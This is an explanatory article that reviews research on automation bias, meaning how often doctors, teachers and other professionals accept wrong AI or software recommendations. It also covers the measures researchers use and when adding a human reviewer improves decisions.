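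Half of the participants had 45 seconds for each case, and 50 of their decisions went unrecorded. The researchers counted these as rejections, assuming that someone who trusted a recommendation would have accepted it in time. Excluding these 50 decisions raises acceptance of wrong recommendations slightly, to 51.7 per cent, and lowers rejection of correct ones from 16.5 to 13.1 per cent. The main finding still holds, but the apparent under-reliance depends noticeably on how the unrecorded decisions are counted.

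A bigger limitation is that nobody gave a diagnosis before seeing the recommendation, and no comparison group worked without recommendations. Some participants might have made the same mistakes unaided, particularly since nurses do not ordinarily make all such diagnoses independently. The study measures acceptance of wrong advice, like the 58 errors that pass the clerk, but not how many of those acceptances were harmful switches. The software was also wrong more than half the time, far more often than a system a clinic would be likely to buy.

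Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did ask for judgements before showing any AI feedback. They collected data in 2021 from 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant received three sets of X-rays of the hand, arm or shoulder region, chosen at random from 21. Participants said whether each image showed an abnormality, then answered again after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI. After going through all the images in a set, they saw the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage, and answered once more. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 sets.

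Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 32.7 per cent of cases, compared with 19.3 per cent for qualified radiographers. Students said they had reconsidered but kept their answer in another 27.0 per cent of cases, and radiographers in 12.9 per cent. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell between the first and last judgements by 9.6 percentage points for students and 4.3 for radiographers.

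Meanwhile, trust in the AI, rated from 0 to 5, fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Students' trust was slightly higher throughout, so the ratings carried some information, but both groups still let the AI change their answers as their trust fell. The study did not match each person's trust to their switches. Some participants also left before giving a final rating, so part of the fall could come from a change in who was answering.

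Rainey and colleagues report the direction of switching only as the net change in a group's accuracy, so harmful and beneficial switches can cancel out. They also compare first judgements of single images with final judgements of whole sets, so some of the change may come from seeing all the images together. Participants judged each whole set just before they saw the AI's diagnosis, and those judgements would have been the natural baseline, but the researchers left them out of the analysis. Unaided accuracy was only 52 per cent on a yes-or-no question, and many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones, so they had more reason to defer to the AI than they would have at a hospital workstation.

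### Estimates on a scale

Many judgements are closer to or further from the truth, rather than right or wrong. Suppose the clerk values a damaged kitchen at £2,000, the software values it at £3,000, and she settles on £2,400. The usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

She moved £400 of the £1,000 towards the software's advice, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

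The formula does not show whether moving was wise. Rosbach and colleagues cite the view that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. That is a good rule when both parties are about equally accurate. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

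best weight = a² ÷ (a² + b²)

where a is the typical size of the clerk's error and b is the software's. If the software's typical error is half the size of hers, the best weight is 0.8, so a clerk who moves halfway is relying on it too little. If it is twice the size of hers, the best weight is 0.2, and the same move is over-reliance.

The weight cannot be calculated if the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero. It can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the clerk reacts to the software's £3,000 by lowering her estimate to £1,800, the weight is −0.2, and if she raises it to £3,500, the weight is 1.5. Researchers often replace such values with 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly people react.

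Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always falls between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The vertical bars mean that the measure ignores the direction of each difference. The clerk's £2,400 still gives 0.4, but her £1,800 now gives 0.14, which looks like slight reliance although she moved away from the advice. Her £3,500 gives 0.75, which looks like partial adoption although she overshot the advice. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the measure loses the direction, so they also used a statistical model.

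In one experiment, experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's predictions. In each round they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The predictions came from a working system, and the researchers added no errors of their own. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made errors of varying size on the rest, much as one in real use might on unfamiliar material.

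To count harmful switches, the study had to classify percentage estimates as right or wrong. It treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. The threshold has a clinical purpose, but it makes the count sensitive to small changes near 25 per cent. If the true value is 30 per cent, an expert who lowers her estimate from 26 to 24 after seeing a low prediction has made a harmful switch. If the true value is 90 per cent, lowering an estimate from 90 to 60 doesn't count as a harmful switch, although the estimate is now 30 points too low.

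The statistical model avoids the threshold by treating the assisted estimate as a mixture:

assisted estimate = constant + β₁ × unaided estimate + β₂ × AI prediction + personal difference + random error

A large β₂ means that assisted estimates tend to follow the AI's predictions, after adjusting for the experts' earlier estimates. The personal difference accounts for experts who generally guess high or low. β₁ was 0.55 and β₂ was 0.44, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret to mean that the AI had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate.

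That interpretation is doubtful, because the experts and the AI were all trying to estimate the same true value. If a pathologist ignored the AI and made a fresh estimate, it would still resemble both her old estimate and the AI's prediction, to the extent that all three were accurate. If the three were equally accurate, their errors were independent and the images varied widely, the model would assign weights of nearly one half to both her old estimate and the AI's prediction, even though the AI had no influence. Rosbach and colleagues mention that such models are hard to interpret when the person and the adviser share information. A group that repeated the task without the AI after two weeks would have shown how much of the 0.44 came from the AI's influence, but the study had no such group.

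The same gap makes it hard to compare their findings with other studies. They cite an average weight of about 0.3 for advice in general and about 0.45 for advice from algorithms in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. The figures come from different people doing different tasks, so they do not show that software is more persuasive than a person giving the same advice.

### Measuring review at work

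An experimenter knows the right answers and can decide which outputs will be wrong, whereas an insurer often never learns which claims were genuine and usually has to rely on whatever its computers record. The people and tasks also differ. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, while an insurer's clerks are experienced. In most of this research, participants accept or reject advice on questions with a fixed right answer, but an insurer may use software that drafts letters, which have no single correct wording.

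The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. The clerk's rate is 8.7 per cent, as her final judgement differs from the software's output on 87 claims. She is right in 42 of these overrides and wrong in 45, so she ends up three claims behind the software alone. Other clerks could have the same override rate and very different accuracy. One who chose 87 overrides at random could catch about nine errors and finish with an accuracy of 83.0 per cent, while one who overrode only wrong outputs could reach 98.7 per cent.

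A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because it may mean that the software rarely needs correcting or that nobody is checking it. The insurer can interpret the rate only if it has an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. If an audit finds errors in 10 per cent of outputs and clerks override 2 per cent, at least 80 errors in every 1,000 claims are getting through, even if every override is correct.

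The time spent on each case can show that some reviews were too short to be real. A clerk who approves a 12-page file in four seconds has not read it. But a long time proves little, since she may have been reading carefully or doing something else. Averages are particularly unhelpful, because a clerk who spends five seconds on half of her claims and 175 seconds on the others has the same average as one who spends 90 seconds on each. A record of whether a clerk opened the invoice would be better evidence, but only of weak automation bias.

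Seeded errors, which the insurer plants among the software's recommendations, come closest to an experiment. The insurer counts how many the clerk rejects and makes sure that none of the resulting decisions reaches a policyholder. The planted errors need to resemble the software's real mistakes, because a clerk who catches an absurd recommendation may still miss a plausible one. The insurer also needs to plant enough errors for a precise estimate. If the clerk catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent, whereas 60 out of 100 would narrow the range to roughly 50 to 70 per cent. But if the software is wrong about 1 per cent of the time, planting 20 errors in 1,000 claims nearly triples the error rate, and a clerk who notices may start checking more carefully than usual.

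If the planted errors were like the 100 in the example, the clerk would catch about 42 per cent of them. The insurer would know that she misses most errors, but not whether the recommendations misled her or the claims were simply difficult. To find out, it could give the same files to similar clerks without any recommendation. If they decided 70 per cent correctly, the recommendations would be causing many of her mistakes. If they decided only 42 per cent correctly, a better warning about automation bias would be unlikely to help, because clerks would get most of those claims wrong even on their own.

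## How often do expert reviewers miss the machine's errors?

In experiments, professionals missed anywhere from under a tenth to about four fifths of the machine's wrong outputs. Intensive-care physicians stopped or queried nearly all of the dangerous drug doses that researchers showed them, whereas radiologists new to mammography misjudged most of the breast scans that came with a wrong suggestion. An average of these figures would mean little, because the researchers chose how many errors to include, how obvious to make them and what to count as a miss.

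### Wrong suggestions on breast scans

The highest miss rates come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 scans with the help of a purported AI system. For each scan, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading breast findings and helping doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

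| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right, per cent | Correct when the suggestion was wrong, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| 5 very experienced | nearly 11 years | 82.3 | 45.5 |

On the 12 scans with wrong suggestions, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category two or three times on average, and the most experienced five or six times. All three experience groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so their results on those scans would not have shown who was better at catching errors.

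The beginners had some reason to defer to the system, since they gave its accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The specialists' deference is harder to explain. Thomas Dratsch, the study's lead author, says in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that he had expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected highly experienced ones.

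The radiologists never read the scans without suggestions, so the fall from 80 to 20 per cent reflects both the harm of wrong suggestions and the loss of help from right ones. Nobody knows how many of the 12 scans the beginners would have got right alone. A radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category would also be counted as making an error, although she had not followed the software. The very experienced group had only five people, so its 45.5 per cent is a rough figure.

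A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham has since supplied the missing baseline (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026, *Automation bias in action*). Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone. Six weeks later they judged the same cases with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. The product's errors were real, but the researchers had chosen the cases to include many of them. The AI missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 healthy women.

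Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, a typical reader found about ten when reading alone but five or six when reading with the AI, a fall in median sensitivity from 71 per cent to 39. These are omission errors, since the readers had found many of the same cancers without the AI six weeks earlier.

When the AI raised false alarms, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, unexpectedly rose from 21 to 39 per cent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal scan on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone. Only two did so when the AI placed three prompts on the scan. The prompts carried low suspicion scores of 10 and 35 per cent, which may have reassured readers about areas that had worried them before.

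Both results could have arisen without automation bias. On these 28 cases, the readers flagged fewer women in the second round, whether or not the women had cancer. If the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone, their sensitivity would have fallen and their specificity risen even without automation bias. A second round without the AI would have shown which explanation was right, but the study had none. Readers' eyes settled on the missed cancers 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it, which suggests that they searched less with the AI, but the difference is small. Chen's team called the work a pilot and asked others to use it mainly for designing further studies.

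AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases.

### An unfair grade

Mammograms are hard to read, and some of the missed errors might have been too hard for any reader to catch. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used a task in which teachers could work out the right grade by counting correct answers. They sent each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the 5, and the others read that an AI system had. The teachers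 then entered the grade they thought the student deserved.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged ended up three points from the fair grade in either version.

| Average distance from the fair grade, in points | Suggestion labelled as a colleague's | Suggestion labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh suggestion (fair grade 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Lenient suggestion (fair grade 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the suggestion was harsh, teachers removed just over half of the error if it was labelled as a colleague's and just under half if it was labelled as the AI's. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22 per cent, or 0.30 points, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. Without those adjustments, the difference is 0.20 points, or 14 per cent. By either estimate, students lost only a fraction of a point because of the AI label, much less than they lost from the error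 teachers left uncorrected under both labels.

When the suggestion was lenient, the label made no reliable difference. Under both labels, teachers corrected lenient errors less than harsh ones, perhaps because they were reluctant to give any student a 2. They removed between a third and two fifths of the lenient error. The estimate of the AI label's effect in the lenient version is imprecise, and its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. However, an analysis that combined the two versions found that the label's effect differed significantly between them, so the asymmetry probably isn't just noise.

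The teachers who deferred most to the harsh AI grade were ones a school would be unlikely to worry about. The AI label widened the gap by 0.46 points among those under 51, by 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, by 0.49 among those most confident with technology and by 0.53 among humanities teachers. It had little or no measurable effect on older teachers, those with only a first degree, those less confident with technology, or teachers of science and mathematics. Rigissa Megalokonomou, a co-author, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The data are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it, because a clear effect in one group and none in another can still be a chance difference, and the margins of error overlap for some of the comparisons, including age.

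Megalokonomou explains the asymmetry by arguing that people take strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. The teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities after giving their own grade, and in the harsh version perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73 per cent of the label's effect. But someone who has just let a 5 stand has a motive to rate its source highly. The teachers also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's on average, even when both had been harsh, which counts against the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more able. They were also somewhat unwilling to let AI grade, with an average of about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5.

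Each teacher graded one exercise online, with no student waiting for the result. Some wrote that a grade should allow for illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances, so teachers who chose not to give the fair grade of 8 may have been considering such factors. That could explain part of the gap between their grades and the fair grade, but not a difference between labels, because the labels were assigned at random.

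### Physicians with training in AI

Deference to a machine can still do considerable harm after fairly extensive training, as a trial in Pakistan showed in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes the trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

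Three physicians scored the answers for the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group given flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 8 to 20. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

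These averages understate the effect of the flawed recommendations, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If that group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, its average on the other three must have been about 62 per cent, some 23 points below the first group's. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the drop among those who did would be about 33 points. Both calculations rest on assumptions, but they show how averaging over all cases and physicians can hide a larger effect on some of them.

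The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Every physician also received recommendations, so the 14-point difference includes any benefit the first group got from sound advice. The age of the model, GPT-4o, matters little here because the researchers supplied the errors themselves, as Shaw and Nave did in their puzzle experiments. A later trial used ChatGPT-5.1 for this purpose and tested warnings as a remedy (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

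### Would any wrong advice do the same?

The Pakistani trial may not demonstrate automation bias. Wrong advice might have lowered the scores just as much if it had come from a textbook or a consultant. Qazi and colleagues cannot rule this out because no group in their trial received the same errors attributed to a colleague.

The teacher experiment included that comparison, and it mostly supports the objection. Teachers who believed a colleague had suggested the harsh grade still ended up 1.4 points from the fair one. The AI label added another 0.2 or 0.3 points. When the suggested grade was lenient, the label had no detectable effect. If physicians respond as teachers did, most of the damage in Pakistan came from the advice being wrong, and only a little from its coming from a machine.

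Nobody graded the same exercise without a suggestion, so part of the 1.4 points may come from the teachers' own ideas about grading. A wrong grade with the correct answers ticked beside it is very different from a wrong diagnosis supported by fluent arguments. The label also mattered much more in the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, so there is no general answer yet to how much the machine adds.

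The objection matters less to a patient than it seems to, because a physician who follows bad advice makes the same mistake whether it came from a person or a machine. But the source does affect how far the mistake spreads. A consultant who misunderstands a disease misleads the colleagues who ask her, while a hospital that installs one diagnostic system exposes all its physicians to the same error. Teaching people about machines is a sensible remedy if they defer to machines in particular. But if they defer to any suggestion that reaches them before they have thought about the case, a course on language models doesn't address the cause, which would help explain the disappointing scores after 20 hours of one.

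### Tumour cells and drug doses

The pathology experiment produced a much lower figure, with harmful switches in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues note that this is within the range of 6 to 11 per cent that a 2012 review found across several medical fields. But the 560 include estimates where a harmful switch was not possible. If one was possible in only 100 of them, the rate among those would be 38 per cent, close to the Milan figure.

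Under a ten-second countdown, experts did not make harmful switches more often, but the switches left their final estimates further from the truth. Experts with more professional experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. But experts who felt more confident while seeing the AI's prediction had relied on it more. A laboratory that asked its pathologists how certain they were of a finding could therefore get the most confident answers from those who had relied most on the software.

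Physicians in an intensive-care simulation did far better than any of these groups. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and the physician could revise the doses. The experimenters then asked whether the physician would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically.

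Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with doses far too high or too low. The physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, about 63 out of 76. They either stopped or asked for a senior colleague's opinion on 92 per cent, leaving about six unchallenged. They also stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. The fair comparison is between the 29 and the 83 per cent, since both count only stopped recommendations. The abstract instead compares the 29 with the 92 per cent, which includes requests for a senior opinion, and physicians often made those requests after safe recommendations too.

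Physicians who rejected a bad recommendation were sometimes still influenced by it. On average, physicians shifted their own dose of the blood-pressure drug by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. A physician can refuse an absurd dose and still prescribe more than she would have without seeing it, yet a record of her refusal would look like successful review. Fortunately, the physicians who changed their doses the most tended to be those who also asked for a second opinion.

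Eye-tracking data from half of the physicians suggests how they caught the errors. They looked at the AI screen 37 per cent more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but they did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the patient, or spend more time on the system's explanations. Most seem to have recognised the wrong dose on sight, from what they already knew about the patient. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse urged them up to three times to change their minds, but only two physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation.

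Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions favoured this result. They chose extreme doses because experts disagree about the right ones, which may have inflated the share of recommendations that physicians stopped. The physicians were under no time pressure, and they had been told that the system had passed tests on past data but had never been trialled with current patients. Few hospitals would be so candid when introducing a product. Asking physicians whether they would stop a recommendation also encourages them to look for a reason to do so.

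Physicians stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations, which shows that professionals can rely too little on software as well as too much. In a 2025 online experiment, 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions with AI advice and generally relied on it little. Such reviewers are unlikely to adopt the machine's mistakes, but they also lose most of the benefit of its correct advice. A low rate of harmful switching among them is not evidence that they examined the advice well.

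### Why the rates differ so much

Set side by side, the experiments differ in almost everything that could affect a miss rate.

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | How a reviewer could tell | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | Judging the scan afresh | Wrong final category on 55 to 80 per cent, depending on experience |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | Finding a cancer with no prompt, or dismissing a prompt | 61 per cent of the cancers the AI missed (29 per cent without AI) |
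| Goulas and colleagues | The only one shown | Counting the correct answers | About half of the error in a harsh AI grade |
| Festor and colleagues | 2 of 6 | Recognising an extreme dose | 17 per cent not stopped, 8 per cent neither stopped nor escalated |

Whether reviewers catch an error seems to depend mostly on how visible it is. An extreme dose is easy to spot because it contradicts something every intensive-care physician knows. A wrong category for a breast scan can be plausible, and the radiologist must reassess the whole scan to detect it. A missing prompt is even harder to notice because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with. The teachers are the exception, since their error was the easiest to find and they still left about half of it uncorrected. Perhaps this is because a 5 looks like a cautious grade for almost any student, and because moving from 5 to 7 feels like a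 correction even when the right grade is 8.

Some cases are hard with or without the software. The Nottingham readers missed 29 per cent of the relevant cancers when they worked alone, so no safeguard against automation bias could have reduced their miss rate to zero. Of the four experiments in the table, only theirs has a baseline that separates errors caused by the software from those readers would have made anyway. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the beginners' 80 per cent may be due mostly to the software or partly to their having only five months of experience.

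Expertise helps, but not reliably. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study got more than twice as many of the misleading scans right as the beginners did, and experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Yet the screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, still lost nearly half of their sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed. In the intensive-care simulation, senior physicians stopped slightly more unsafe recommendations than junior ones (83 per cent against 79), but the difference was well within chance, and the juniors compensated by asking for help far more often. Among the teachers, years of experience made no significant difference to the effect of the AI label.

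Nearly all of these experiments use artificial error rates, which could distort the results in either direction. Reviewers who see a wrong output every two or three cases may grow suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work, in which case real miss rates are higher. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Festor and colleagues always began with a safe one, which should have reduced such suspicion. But researchers who pick cases because the software failed on them may also be picking cases that people find difficult, in which case real miss rates are lower. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats results from simulated readings and from trials without the right comparison group as signals for further research, and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

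The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on how often the software is wrong as well as on the reviewer's miss rate. If the software is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a reviewer who misses 80 per cent of its errors lets through eight in every 1,000 cases. If it is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a reviewer who misses only 10 per cent of its errors lets through ten in every 1,000.

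## Does giving a person the final say improve decisions overall?

A reviewer can catch many of the software's errors and still make decisions worse, because she may also overturn outputs that were right. The clerk who decided 1,000 claims corrected 42 wrong outputs and spoiled 45 right ones, so the insurer would have done slightly better without her. Her final say is worth having only if her good overrides prevent more harm than her bad ones cause:

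p × c × G > (1 − p) × f × B

where p is the software's error rate, c is the share of its wrong outputs that she corrects, f is the share of its right outputs that she spoils, G is the harm that an average good override prevents and B is the harm that an average bad one causes. The insurer also has to pay her, so in practice the difference must at least cover her time.

If all mistakes are equally harmful and the software gets one claim in ten wrong, a clerk's review improves decisions overall only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, because there are nine right outputs for every wrong one. She overrides 42 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of only 8.4, so she adds more mistakes than she corrects. In general, the ratio must exceed (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the software's error rate. If that rate fell to 1 per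 cent, she would need a ratio of more than 99.

Mistakes are rarely equally harmful, though. Of the clerk's 42 good overrides, 24 saved genuine claims and 18 stopped payments on forged ones. If refusing a genuine claim does three times as much harm as paying a forged one, those overrides prevent 90 units of harm. If she refused genuine claims in 10 of her 45 bad overrides and paid forged ones in the other 35, those cause 65 units, and her review is worthwhile. If she instead refused 35 genuine claims and paid 10 forged ones, they cause 115 units, and her review does more harm than good.

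The relative harm of the two kinds of mistake matters even more in medicine. The intensive-care physicians in the London simulation stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29 per cent of the safe ones. If stopping a safe recommendation were as harmful as letting an unsafe one through, their review would reduce harm overall only if more than about 26 per cent of recommendations were unsafe. But stopping a safe dose may mean only a short delay. If letting an unsafe dose through is 50 times as harmful, that threshold falls to about 0.7 per cent.

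### Better than the person, worse than the machine

Whether review helps also depends on what would happen without it. A hospital that must have a doctor make the decision needs to know whether she decides better with the software than without it, while a hospital that could let the software decide alone needs to know whether adding a doctor's review improves the decisions.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people, AI systems and combinations of the two across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse by 0.23 standard deviations than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. In over 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output,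 so the results bear directly on human review.

A follow-up by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers many more experiments, including newer ones with generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the rest may show that people do better with AI, but not whether they improved on what the AI would have done without them.

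Much of the medical evidence also compares clinicians using AI with clinicians working alone, rather than with AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 such studies and found that clinicians detected 79 per cent of cancers with AI and 66 per cent without it. They correctly cleared 87 per cent of healthy patients with AI and 82 per cent without it. The overall difference was not statistically significant. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of decision aids that explain their outputs, found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

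The averages in the 2024 analysis combine two very different results. The combination of person and AI beat both by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks.

| Correct answers, per cent | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
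|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

If people and the AI made their errors independently, both would be wrong on about 12 per cent of the hotel reviews and 5 per cent of the birds. Someone who always knew which to believe could therefore have scored about 88 per cent on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. Both tasks left plenty of room for improvement, but only the people who knew birds achieved most of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the results.

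This result is a problem for using human review as a safeguard on very accurate software, because people are least likely to improve on a system that outperforms them. But the analysis doesn't show that review is useless. Results varied greatly between experiments, and researchers chose the tasks, which may not resemble real workplaces. The analysis also didn't account for some mistakes being more harmful than others, so a person and software together could have scored slightly lower but still prevented the most harmful errors.

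Most of the experiments also did not tell participants whether their decisions had been right, so they may underestimate what experienced reviewers could do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analysed the 2024 data, found tentative evidence of better results in the experiments that did.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better reader

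A person can have useful information of her own, receive accurate advice and still gain nothing from the advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI system's probabilities for various conditions. Since many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

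The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but on average came no closer to the panel's diagnoses. They also took about 4 per cent longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI had not used, reduced the average distance between their estimates and the panel's diagnoses by 4 per cent.

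The AI improved individual readings when it assigned a condition a very low probability, and made them worse when the probability was in the middle range. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own.

One patient in ten has a certain abnormality. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance for this patient at 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then puts it at 40 per cent, which is odds of 2 to 3, six times the average patient's odds of 1 to 9. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, she should multiply her odds by six, which gives 6 to 4, or a 60 per cent chance.

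But she and the AI have looked at the same image, and the faint shadow that raised her estimate probably raised the AI's too. She needs to know how often, among patients whose X-rays look like this one, the AI gives 40 per cent to those with the abnormality and to those without it. If those with it usually get much higher probabilities, 40 per cent might be twice as common among those without it. The AI's output would then be mildly reassuring, and she should halve her odds from 0.25 to 0.125, a chance of 11 per cent.

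Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, so the radiologist in this example would treat the 40 per cent as a reason to raise her estimate. The radiologists they studied also gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, when the correct weight was 1. If the radiologist in the example does the same and gives her own evidence full weight, her new odds are 0.25 × 6^0.26, or about 0.40. Her estimate rises from 20 to 28 per cent, when it should have fallen to 11 per cent.

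If she had understood that the AI's output was reassuring but given it too little weight, her estimate would have fallen to about 17 per cent, which is still an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues show that someone who makes only this mistake always benefits from the AI. Ignoring the overlap makes its output harmful. Urging this radiologist to trust the AI more would therefore make her estimate worse, pushing it towards 60 per cent.

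The researchers tested this account by sorting readings according to what someone who ignored the overlap would do with the AI's output.

| Someone who ignored the overlap would move | Share of readings, per cent | Actual change in distance from the panel with AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and no further than she should | 25.1 | −0.095 |
| In the right direction, but further than the evidence warrants | 52.4 | +0.032 |
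| In the wrong direction | 22.5 | +0.042 |

The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.22 overall, so the improvement in the first row is substantial. But it applies to only a quarter of the readings, and the smaller losses on the rest cancel it out almost exactly.

These radiologists relied too little on the AI overall, while the mammography readers in earlier experiments often made errors by following it. The findings are compatible because a person can give software too little weight in general and still be swayed by its mistakes.

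Agarwal and colleagues then asked whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI should read each X-ray, given the AI's estimate of the probability that a condition was present. When that probability was very low, the AI did better alone than radiologists who could see its output. When it was intermediate, radiologists did better without seeing the output. Having a radiologist read a case with the AI was rarely the best choice. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the best policy leaves almost every case to the AI, because a radiologist's time costs about $10 a patient. If a missed diagnosis costs much more, the best policy has radiologists read about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output.

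That conclusion comes from the radiologists' observed performance, so it would hold even if the researchers' account of the two mistakes were wrong. It does assume that radiologists will keep making mistakes of some kind, because those who combined the evidence correctly should see the AI's output in many more cases. The analysis also treats one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment even if they knew they were getting only the cases on which the AI was uncertain. The AI was a research system from 2019, and a more accurate one would probably leave fewer cases to the radiologists.

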